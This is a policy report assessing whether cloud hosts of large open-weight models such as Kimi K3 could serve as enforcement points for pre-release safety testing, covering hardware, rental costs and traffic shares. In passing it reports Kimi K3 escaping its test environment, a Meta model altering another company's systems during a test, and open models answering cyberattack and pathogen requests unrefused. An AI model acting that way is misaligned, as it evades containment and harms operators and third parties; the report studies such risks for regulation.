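# Cloud hosts as a point of enforcement for safety testing of large open-weight AI models

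## How open-weight models are run and why their testing is hard to require

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can download, run and change the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through an interface it controls. Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's definition also calls for an account of the training data, which none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included.

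The largest open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and they are far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Many people who want to use such a model therefore pay a company, called a host, to run it for them. A government may have no way to make a foreign or unknown developer test a model for safety before release, but it may be able to make hosts refuse, test or safeguard a model that has not passed.

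### Running a model and testing it

Training produces a model's weights, and running the trained model afterwards is called inference. A computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips, takes in the user's text as a row of tokens (short pieces of words), computes a likely next token, adds it to the row and repeats until the answer is complete. Every answer requires computing, so users need their own or somebody else's chips for as long as they use the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the computing-power thresholds at which AI rules begin to apply, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act, and found that all of them concern training and none attaches a duty to inference.

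A testing requirement is a legal rule that a sufficiently capable model must be tested for dangerous capabilities before anyone releases or offers it. In July 2026, Anthropic called for such a rule to cover both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial stake in how governments treat open ones. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as alignment, meaning whether a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. At worst, an alignment failure results in people losing control of the system.

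*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how well the model carried out cyberattacks in tests by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. In one test, the institutes gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and counted how many steps of a 32-step attack it completed. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the full attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes also asked it to write working exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the one complete attack suggests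 a danger to small, weakly defended firms but provides little evidence about well-guarded ones.

Biology tests measure how much a model would help someone make or spread a pathogen. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, recounts a cruder experiment in which a researcher asked an open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A proper test also has to measure whether the answer would have worked.

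Loss of control is harder to produce deliberately in a test, and some of the evidence so far comes from accidents. MacCarthy cites security researchers who saw Kimi K3 escape its test environment, though it did not break into anything outside. MacCarthy also cites a closed model from Meta that altered another company's systems during a test.

### Why a duty on the developer is not enough

The developer is the obvious party to test a model, because it has the weights first and can withhold them, but relying on the developer does not work for three kinds of release.

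The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek built several of the leading open models of 2026, and an American or British testing order has little force against a company in Beijing that puts a model online. MacCarthy regards jurisdiction as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China to solve it. Anthropic likewise concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective.

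The developer may also be unknown, so a regulator would not know whom to order to test the model. Or the weights may have leaked, in which case the developer did not choose to release them and may have followed every rule about release. Both happened on a small scale in January 2024, when an anonymous account posted a model under the name Miqu. Days later, the French company Mistral acknowledged that it was an older model of its own, which an employee of one of its customers had leaked.

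Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made the closed GPT-4o flatter users excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users can switch off any filter supplied with the weights, and they can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing requests. Thousands of open models with their safeguards trained away are already in circulation.

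Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies survive. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, says that monitoring, filters and user bans require control over access, so nobody can apply them universally to public weights. A host controls access to its own copy, so it can filter and log requests, ban users and withdraw the model much as a closed developer can, but only for the share of traffic it carries.

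### Five ways to use an open model

The way an open-weight model is used determines who runs it and who could be given a legal duty.

| Way of use | Who runs the model | Who could carry a duty |
|---|---|---|
| First-party API (the developer's own paid service) | The developer | The developer, if the law reaches it |
| Host | A company such as Together AI or Fireworks | The host, which chose the model and sells its outputs |
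| Router in front of hosts | One of several hosts | The host, and the router that sends it customers |
| Rented chips | The user, with software of the user's choosing | The compute provider, which knows the customer but not necessarily the model; the user |
| Owned chips | The user | The user |

Developers often offer a model through their own API before releasing its weights. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes using the model through Moonshot's API on 23 October, when the company had promised the weights for 4 November. For those twelve days, the model was in practice closed. The weights then appeared on Hugging Face, the main public library of model files, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

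Once a developer releases a model's weights, hosts compete with it to serve the model. For Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis lists Databricks, DigitalOcean, Nebius and others beside Moonshot's own service, and DeepInfra advertises the model at about 5% below Moonshot's price. Large businesses have another reason to use a host owned by a big cloud company, such as Amazon Bedrock, because the model then sits next to the rest of their systems and data, as Technically explains. Hosting can resemble renting out machines. DeepInfra, for example, also sells a private endpoint, which is a deployment for a single customer. That still counts as hosting here, because DeepInfra runs the model and can know which one it is. A customer that rents bare machines and loads the weights itself is self-hosting, even though another company owns the chips.

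Suppose a programmer's tool sends a question to OpenRouter, a large router, and names Kimi K3 as the model. OpenRouter compares the hosts that offer Kimi K3 on price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for Kimi K3 listed 20 hosts in November 2026. The chosen host runs the question through its copy of the weights and returns the answer. The host may own its chips or use those of a compute provider such as CoreWeave. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that CoreWeave has said more than half of its fleet now serves inference.

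Companies further along this chain know less about each request. The router has the user's account, the name of the model and the text of the question. The host has the model and the text, but its customer is the router, unless the user has supplied their own API key for that host. The chip owner may know little more than which host pays the bill.

If the host drops Kimi K3 because nobody has tested it, OpenRouter's software picks from the other nineteen hosts, and the user probably notices nothing. One host's refusal therefore has very little effect on routed traffic. A duty would have to bind nearly all of the hosts, or else the router as well.

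### What makes a chokepoint

In this report, a chokepoint is a step that most uses of a model must pass through and that few actors control. The law must be able to reach those actors, and they must be able to tell what is permitted from what is forbidden. The candidates differ in which of these four conditions they fail.

Chip owners were the first candidate for a point of enforcement. Ansari traces the idea to Egan and Heim, who wanted the United States to make compute providers verify their customers, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. He thinks their argument about training also applies to inference, although checks designed for a few large customers running long jobs would have to handle many small automated requests. The large chip owners are few, and the law can reach most of them. They are weakest on the last condition, because a customer who rents a bare machine can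 run anything on it.

Hugging Face is another possible point of enforcement. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of how people run models on their own machines, describes it as close to an "obligatory passage point", and MacCarthy lists it with the big clouds as a place that a US ban could reach. It is one company and can see what it distributes. But a user needs it only once, to download the model, and can get the same file elsewhere, including from people who already have it. A cloud host has to run inference for every question, so it is a better place to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous a month after release.

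The objection to enforcing through hosts concerns the first two conditions. Ansari reports Alexander's view that capable open models have made computing-power chokepoints partly obsolete, because their use is not concentrated in a few clouds. This may be true of small models and false of very large ones. Covering "most uses" may also not be enough, since a step that 95% of requests pass through could still miss the few that do the damage.

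### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are months behind closed ones, though the length of the lag depends on what one measures. If they were years behind, none of this would matter much, because defenders would have had years to prepare for whatever an open model could do, and governments would have had years of experience with closed models of the same strength.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open models by how long ago a public closed model had first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Laboratories may have reached those scores earlier in private. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to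 six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, so an index of public tests may understate the lag.

For a testing requirement, how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous skills matters more than how far they lag in general. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In its own tests, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

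AISI treats this lag as preparation time for defenders. In April 2026 it recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of six or seven months would bring open models to the same level in October or November, though this estimate is rough and AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat these jumps. Still, a report of 29 October on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes GLM-5.3 turning Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits, for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. It is reasonable to test an open model that can do this.

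### The argument in six premises

The case for enforcing a testing requirement through hosts depends on all of the following conditions, but some matter more than others. A duty on hosts would still have some value if hosts accounted for only four-fifths of the models' use, but it would have none if the courts struck it down.

1. Frontier-scale open models need hardware that few people own. Cheaper chips work against this over time, and so does quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits each at some cost in quality.
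2. Most use of these models therefore runs through a manageable number of hosts. Users who rent or own chips fall outside, as do those who go straight to the developer's API.
3. Lawmakers can state a workable duty, and somebody can do the test without the developer. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release and days before its weights were due, but the model's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests.
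4. Hosts and regulators can tell which model is running. Anyone can fine-tune an untested model, rename it and upload it again.
5. The law can impose the duty. The present American review of new models is voluntary and, by MacCarthy's account, leaves open weights out.
6. Dangerous use would fall and not merely move elsewhere.

The last premise is the most strongly opposed. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, argues that unless China also bans a model, an American ban hurts honest users without improving safety, because bad actors can still easily use the model. Anthropic makes a similar point about forbidding US businesses to use Chinese models, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. That holds for users, but a legitimate host can have criminal customers, and a duty on the host is aimed at them. MacCarthy answers that bans on guns and money laundering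 are worth having even though they don't stop determined offenders either. Lambert is surely right about models that fit on a laptop, but to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, an offender needs a machine that can hold it as well as the download.

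## The hardware a frontier-scale open model needs

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under its own licence. Whether a machine can run the model depends first on how much memory the machine's chips have. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the model's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 TB. The 96 published files total 1.56 TB because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights and some parts of the model keep more than 4 bits per weight.

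An AI chip has its own fast memory, and a standard server holds eight chips. With most kinds of chip, one server has too little memory for a frontier-scale open model.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Eight chips together | Room for K3's 1,561 GB? | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | No | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | No | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | No, by 25 GB | 16 |
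| Nvidia B300, AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | Yes | 8 |

The number of chips needed goes up in jumps because the usual way of splitting the model gives every chip an equal share of each layer. For K3, that works only with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips. Twenty H100s would just about hold the files, but this method can't divide the model among twenty. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*, a release note from the makers of a widely used program for serving models, says that K3 "can barely fit" even in a server of eight B300s.

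### Why the whole model has to be in memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its weights for any one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, lists 104 billion active weights per token, less than 4% of the total. Nearly every one of its 93 layers contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a selector that picks 16 of them for each token.

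The design saves a great deal of computing, but the machine still needs enough memory for all of the model's weights, not just 104 billion of them. The selector picks again in every layer for every token, so any expert may be needed next. If an expert is not in memory, the machine has to fetch it from disk, which is hundreds of times slower than the memory of an AI chip.

The model also needs working memory for a cache of intermediate results, which it stores for each token to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. K3's cache is unusually small for a model of its size because 69 of its layers keep a fixed-size summary and only the other 24 store something for every token.

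AMD calculated how much memory this takes on a server with eight of its 288 GB chips. Every chip keeps its own copy of some parts of the model, so the weights take up slightly more than an eighth of their total size on each one. That is 205 GB, leaving 83 GB free. A text of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, needs about 14.5 GB per chip for the growing part of the cache alone, so the server could process at most five such texts at once. This limit would rarely affect a lone user but would affect a company with thousands of customers, so vLLM's instructions for running the model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recommend more than one server for real traffic.

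### Why a host pays less per token

A chip has to read weights from its memory before it can compute with them, and when it serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading. For each token K3 writes, 104 billion weights must be read, or roughly 52 GB at 4 bits. According to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that hosts the model, memory speed limits how fast a model writes, and computing speed limits how fast it processes the user's text.

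Hosts get around the memory limit by batching. They collect requests from many users and compute the next token for all of them together, so the chip reads a weight once for every request that needs it. One person who ran K3 on sixteen H200s posted measurements on Moonshot AI's page for the model. The chips generated 16.8 tokens a second with a single request and 146.9 with 54 requests at once, almost nine times as many. But the typical wait for a 512-token answer rose from 28 seconds to 60.

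A large host should gain more than this. Because each token uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, 54 users mostly need different experts. If the selectors picked at random, each expert that the chips read would serve fewer than two users on average, compared with about 18 if there were a thousand users. A host's chips are also busy for more of the day, whereas a lone user pays for idle chips while reading the answer and thinking of the next question.

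### Renting the chips for a short task

The day after Moonshot published the weights, the compute provider Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of its own H100s, an older chip that vLLM's recommendations did not include. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) lists every command and the cost of each stage. A customer opens an account, enters billing details and starts four machines with eight chips each. Preparing the machines took about 8 minutes, downloading the weights took 32, and loading the model took 11. K3 was answering prompts after 52 minutes, at a total cost of about $55.

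Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for surplus capacity, which it can take back when it needs the chips, and $80 an hour at the ordinary rate. At the lower rate, a day costs $1,536 and a full year about $560,000. Buying a server with eight of the newest chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. Few people could justify buying a server or renting for a year, but a great many could pay for a day's rental.

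For an honest user, renting chips makes sense only at very high volume. At $3 per million input tokens, $64 buys about 21 million tokens from a host, so chips rented for $64 an hour would have to process more than that every hour to be cheaper. Prices have since fallen. Willison lists K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so $64 buys 32 million input tokens or 6.4 million output tokens.

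Hyperstack's machines fell far short of that. They generated 5.8 tokens a second for one user and 14 a second in total for four users. At the higher rate, about 50,000 tokens an hour, a million output tokens cost roughly $1,270, compared with $10 from Moonshot.

This set-up was unusually slow because the H100 has to convert K3's 4-bit weights before computing with them, and because the four machines exchanged data over an ordinary network. On sixteen of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 when a small second model predicted several tokens ahead for K3 to check. At 370 a second, the chips produce 1.3 million tokens an hour, which Moonshot would sell for about $13. Renting sixteen chips would cost $32 an hour at Hyperstack's rate for the older H100, and GB300s cost more. A lone user cannot match a host's price on any hardware, because a host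 splits the hardware's cost among many customers.

Someone whom every host has refused will not make this comparison, though, and only needs to be able to afford the task. Amazon (2026) tested K3.1 Pro on a set of software-engineering tasks and found an average cost of $1.58 per task. At $10 per million output tokens, that pays for at most 158,000 tokens. Hyperstack's cluster, working on four requests at a time, would need about three hours to generate that many, which would cost about $200. That is more than a hundred times the host's price, but almost any criminal business could still afford it.

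The mark-up would matter more on long jobs. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 produced cost about $1,000 each, and a hundred times that, $100,000, is a lot even for a well-organised gang. An attacker who understood batching could avoid much of the mark-up by running dozens of attempts at once, which is a sensible way to look for exploits anyway, or by renting newer chips. The mark-up would therefore fall most heavily on unskilled people with a single long task, while skilled groups with many targets would recover a good part of the host's advantage.

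Premise 1 is therefore true of owning the hardware but not of getting access to it. A duty on hosts alone would block the cheap and easy way to use an untested model, but people could still run one with an hour's preparation, a few hundred dollars and the ability to follow published instructions. To prevent that too, the law would have to involve compute providers, which know who is paying but may not know what the customer runs.

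### The newest large models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has overtaken K3 as the strongest open model, needs no new hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training, and the download page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same number of weights, 2.8 trillion. Anyone who had set up machines for K3 in July should have been able to replace the files in November and run a considerably better model on the same chips.

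Mistral Large 4, another recent release, is much smaller, with about a trillion weights. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts its requirements at an eight-chip server with more than 1 TB of chip memory. A trillion weights would need that much at 8 bits each, and eight H200s would provide enough.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, needs even less hardware. It has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and Amazon distributes them in the same 4-bit format Moonshot chose for K3. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 550 GB, or a little over 600 GB if the format adds as much overhead as it does for K3. One server of H100s could just about hold Ergo, while K3 needs four.

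Ergo is smaller than K3.1 Pro but not much weaker. It solved 65.4% of Amazon's private software-engineering tasks, against 58.6% for K3.1 Pro. Amazon chose those tasks, and K3.1 Pro was ahead on most of the public tests in the same comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. On one test of scientific work, K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%. But on the private tasks Ergo also beat GPT-5.5 (55.3%), one of the closed models in which AISI had seen such a large jump in cyber capability in April. That is uncomfortable because the skills needed to write software are close to those needed to attack it, though not the same.

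Slashdot quotes the news site TechCrunch as doubting how easily Ergo would run elsewhere at first, since Amazon had optimised it for its own chips. Within days, The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster* (2026) described it running on eight linked desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. A hobbyist site is weak evidence, but the machines' combined memory of 1,024 GB supports the claim. NVIDIA (2026) had also published a guide in October to running what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark desktops, which use the same chip.

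### How long the barrier lasts

The largest open model may remain too big for ordinary owners to run on their own hardware for years, since developers keep making larger ones. But a testing requirement targets dangerous skills, and the hardware needed for a given skill keeps getting cheaper. Once a model that runs on a few desktops has the skills that worried K3's testers, refusing to host K3 will achieve little.

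Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. quochuydev's *Kimi K2.5*, a summary of an earlier Moonshot model, lists a version at 8 bits per weight that takes 1.09 TB and another at 1.8 bits that takes about 247 GB, less than a quarter as much. At 1.8 bits, K3 would take roughly 630 to 690 GB.

Quantisation offers less benefit for K3 than it did for its predecessor. K3 already comes at 4 bits, and Moonshot trained it to work well at that precision, so any further cut would go below what it was trained for. How much quality it would lose is uncertain, but the loss should matter most in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 98% of the time will complete the whole attack in about half of its attempts. If quantisation lowers that figure to 95%, it will succeed in about one attempt in five. A heavily quantised K3 might therefore still answer a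 single question about a pathogen nearly as well as before, but be much worse at working its way through a company's network.

K3 can also run without AI chips if the user accepts slow answers. A large server processor can read roughly 600 GB a second from ordinary computer memory. Since K3 has to read about 52 GB of weights for each token, such a machine could write at most 11 tokens a second. Real software will be slower, but half that speed would match what a single user got from Hyperstack's 32 H100s. A server with 2 TB of ordinary memory is expensive, but companies buy such machines for their databases, so an order for one would attract no attention.

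Running the model from disk is even cheaper but hardly practical. A fast solid-state drive reads about 14 GB a second, which would allow one token every four seconds. A short answer would arrive within an hour if the model did not generate much reasoning first, but the 158,000 tokens of the software task above would take a week.

Desktop computers with a lot of memory are in between. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) lists a small machine with 192 GB at $6,799, or about $35 per gigabyte, with a peak power draw of 198 watts. Eight of these would fall 25 GB short of K3's file size, as eight B200s do. Nine would hold it for about $61,000 and together draw about as much power at peak as a hair dryer. Four, at about $27,000, would be enough for Ergo or for K3 at 1.8 bits. These prices are for enough memory to hold the files, not for a working system. The nine machines would also need room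 for the cache and a fast network, and they would be slow.

Renting Hyperstack's cluster for forty days costs as much as buying the nine desktops, so renting is far cheaper for a short task. The attraction of owning is privacy, because no compute provider can ask questions, keep records or close the account.

The remaining way is for small models to catch up. GMI Cloud's *which gpu clouds support kimi k2 and the latest open source llms* sorts the open models of spring 2026 by the hardware they need, and its lower tier starts with models that run on a single gaming card. Google's Gemma 4 26B, for example, has 26 billion weights and uses 4 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 13 GB. A good gaming card has 24 GB or more, so people can run a model of that size without a cloud host, and no duty on hosts could affect who uses it.

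The best measure of how long premise 1 will hold is how far such models trail the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that could run on a single top-end gaming card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That estimate is now out of date, because both groups of models have advanced a lot since then.

Raschka's figures for December 2026 give a newer estimate for a somewhat richer owner. On his general index, the model Ergo, which fits on eight linked desktops, was 84 days further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro, which most people would have to rent a cluster to run. By this measure, the size of the strongest open model kept its level of ability off desktop hardware for about three months.

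Two models are weak evidence for such a number, and the index measures general ability, not skill at cyberattacks or biology. The gap also varies with the task: K3.1 Pro was well ahead of Ergo on the scientific test but behind it on Amazon's private software tasks. The gap could shrink quickly if another developer, like Amazon, gets similar results from fewer weights. Either way, the hardware barrier gives a regulator months, not years. If testers find a dangerous skill in a new open model of K3's size, they should expect a model with that skill to run on a desktop within the year, so a duty on hosts would have to take effect well before then to be of much use.

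## How much use of open models runs through hosts

Most people who want to use a frontier-scale open model have to run it on someone else's chips, but a duty on hosts helps only if the law can reach the company running the model. Traffic is split among the developer's own API, independent hosts, and self-hosting on rented or owned chips. Premise 2 concerns independent hosts because American and European law mostly cannot reach a Chinese developer, but published figures often combine traffic through independent hosts with traffic through the developer's API.

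### Who the hosts are

The large cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both open and closed models through Bedrock, Foundry and Vertex, respectively. Activant Capital reports that Bedrock reaches 80% of the Fortune 100, and that large companies choose such services mainly to meet compliance requirements, control costs and decide where their data is stored. These hosts should be the easiest to regulate because they already have large compliance departments.

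Specialist hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten and DeepInfra make money by running models for others. Together AI and Fireworks have each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. The distinction between specialists and clouds is not always clear. In March 2026, Microsoft built Fireworks' system into Foundry, so Microsoft bills the customer while Fireworks' software runs the model. A law would have to specify which company counts as the host.

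Some chip makers also host models. Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova run them on chips they designed for the purpose, and Nvidia hosts them on a much larger scale. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's published token counts for each host, shows that Nvidia served 978 billion tokens through OpenRouter on 26 August, apparently for free.

Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* distinguishes three kinds of router: marketplaces such as OpenRouter, public gateways such as Vercel's, and gateways such as Kong's that a company runs behind its own firewall. Outsiders can count a router's traffic only if the operator publishes it, so nearly every public estimate relies on OpenRouter's figures.

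### How many hosts there are

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that in November 2026, at least 16 hosts headquartered outside China, including Amazon Bedrock, offered DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash 1017. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 14 hosts for the previous version. Artificial Analysis also tracks ten hosts for Kimi K3 besides Moonshot, its developer.

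The two lists together name 17 hosts, and seven are on both: Baseten, DigitalOcean, Fireworks, Makora, Modal, Parasail and Together AI. Most of the 17 are American, though SiliconFlow is Chinese and Nebius is Dutch. The true number of hosts is higher, since OpenRouter listed 20 for K3 alone, but a regulator could still contact twenty companies individually in little time.

More companies could host a given model than do now. Vantage's table for 26 August has 103 entries, 82 of them with measured traffic, although some of these companies serve only their own models. China has its own market. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 hosts on the Chinese router AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

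Hosts may list a model that gets little use. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had a fair number of hosts but little traffic. Hosts of the same model also differ. Prices for V4.1 Flash vary by a factor of five across the hosts Artificial Analysis tracks, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that quality, speed and availability vary too. The paper's software tested hosts on live traffic and moved requests from an expensive host to a much cheaper one that had passed the tests. Tools like this let customers change hosts without much effort.

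### The developer's API against independent hosts

Studies of OpenRouter data have found that use of open models has grown very fast. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that the four leading laboratories' closed models fell from 64% to 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, even though their volume grew nearly forty-fold. The rest went to open models and to closed models from smaller developers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once accounted for more than half of open-model use, but that by the end of the study period no model had more than 25%. A testing duty would therefore have to cover several developers.

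Those studies count tokens by model, but premise 2 depends on counts by host. Vantage's pages for individual hosts give these counts for V4.1 Flash 1017. On 27 November, DeepSeek's own service handled 6.14 trillion tokens of the model through OpenRouter. DeepInfra, the largest independent host, handled 2.27 trillion. DigitalOcean had 248 billion, Novita 121 billion and StreamLake, a Chinese host, 104 billion.

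DeepSeek thus accounted for 69% of the tokens that these five companies served. Its share across all hosts must be lower, because others offered the model too. Vantage reports that Wafer, the next-largest independent host, served 1.88 trillion tokens across all its models. If all of those were for this DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's share would fall to 57%.

The result could differ on another day. On 5 November, DeepSeek's service handled only 0.73 trillion tokens in total, while DeepInfra handled 1.26 trillion. The share of OpenRouter's traffic held by Tencent, another Chinese developer, fell by 34 percentage points to 12.5% in the week to 27 November. When software picks the host partly on price, a discount or free trial can move trillions of tokens between China and the United States within days.

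The August table covers all models, so it gives a broader but rougher picture. The split below groups its entries by type of company.

| Who served the tokens | Tokens on 26 August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Chinese developers, through their own services | 4.7 trillion | about 55% |
| Independent hosts outside China | 3.0 trillion | about 36% |
| Independent hosts in China | 0.7 trillion | about 9% |
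| Self-hosters | Not counted | Unknown |

The eight developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and StepFun. Some of their tokens will have gone to closed models. The split leaves out Nvidia, which is both a developer and a host. Counting it among the hosts outside China would raise their share to about 42%. The split also leaves out Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. Bedrock's customers on OpenRouter were probably using mostly closed models, because it earned an estimated $6 per million tokens, compared with $0.16 for DeepInfra.

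On these figures, independent hosts outside China carry between a third and two-fifths of this routed traffic, well short of "most". But OpenRouter, an American company, also handled the requests that went to the Chinese developers. A duty on the router could therefore cover traffic that a duty on hosts would miss, at least until users opened accounts directly with DeepSeek.

The largest entry on 26 August, with 4 trillion tokens, was "Stealth", OpenRouter's label for models that developers offer anonymously before launch. These models received more than a fifth of the router's traffic that day. Users could not tell who had made them, although OpenRouter presumably could.

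### Cheap models dominate the counts

Token counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on a model. DeepSeek served 6.14 trillion V4.1 Flash tokens on 27 November. Of these, 98.6% were input, and DeepSeek already had 98.6% of that input in its cache from earlier requests. An AI agent typically resends the whole conversation at every step, so OpenRouter counts the same text many times. Because cached text is discounted, the day's tokens brought in only about $80,000.

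Flash is also DeepSeek's cheap, fast line. The company's more expensive V4 Pro got 21.7 billion tokens from the same service that day, about 1/280 as many as Flash. The models with the most traffic may therefore not be the ones that would most worry a safety tester. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, relies on OpenRouter data that cover only each month's ten most-used open models, which could easily leave out a very capable but expensive model.

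Kimi K3 is a better test of premise 2 because it is the kind of model the premise is about. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. From 18 to 26 July, while Moonshot was the only source, its service averaged 178 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, according to Vantage. In September, it averaged 49 billion.

This fits the idea that users move to independent hosts once they can, but some may have switched to other models instead, and Vantage's page covers only Moonshot's side. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a precedent, however. SemiAnalysis found that their use on independent hosts grew nearly twenty-fold in the months after R1's release in January 2025, while visits to DeepSeek's own website fell.

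Users have good reasons to move from the developer's API to other hosts. Li and colleagues found that choosing among hosts, instead of using DeepSeek's official service, raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. Developers short of chips can't easily match this. If K3 follows the same pattern, the developer's API will matter most in the first weeks, when nobody else can test the weights.

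### What router data miss

Activant Capital estimates that OpenRouter handles only 5–10% of the world's AI tokens and says its customers are disproportionately start-ups and people experimenting. Large companies more often contract directly with a cloud or a specialist host.

Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, but Vantage's August table shows only 50 billion of its tokens passing through OpenRouter in a single day. If the company's figure is right, about one in every 500 tokens it served went through OpenRouter. Activant Capital's description of Fireworks' volume as roughly nine times OpenRouter's looks out of date, since the entries in Vantage's table add up to about 18 trillion tokens for the day.

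Most of the missing tokens come from fine-tunes, which make up 95% of Fireworks' volume and which OpenRouter does not offer. In March 2026, the coding tool Cursor, a Fireworks customer, acknowledged that its Composer 2 agent ran on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Programmers who used that agent were using a Chinese open model, but no count of routed traffic would include that use.

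Direct contracts with American hosts would raise the share within the law's reach, perhaps by a lot. Fireworks' claimed volume alone is several times that of all the independent hosts in the table above. That volume is weaker evidence about the very largest models, because in August Fireworks supported fine-tuning only for models of up to a trillion weights, just over a third of K3's size.

OpenRouter's data, however, excludes people who use DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own services directly, and SemiAnalysis warns that use within China is poorly tracked. A full count would probably show a large Western market, mostly within reach of Western law, and a large Chinese market outside it. The Western market matters more to American and European regulators, though attackers abroad can also use services in China.

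### Self-hosting is nearly invisible

Download counts from Hugging Face are the usual but weak evidence for self-hosting. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year, but notes that downloads do not equal deployment. Counts can understate use when a host downloads a model once and serves it to a million people, and overstate it when an automatic testing system downloads the same file every night without anyone using the model.

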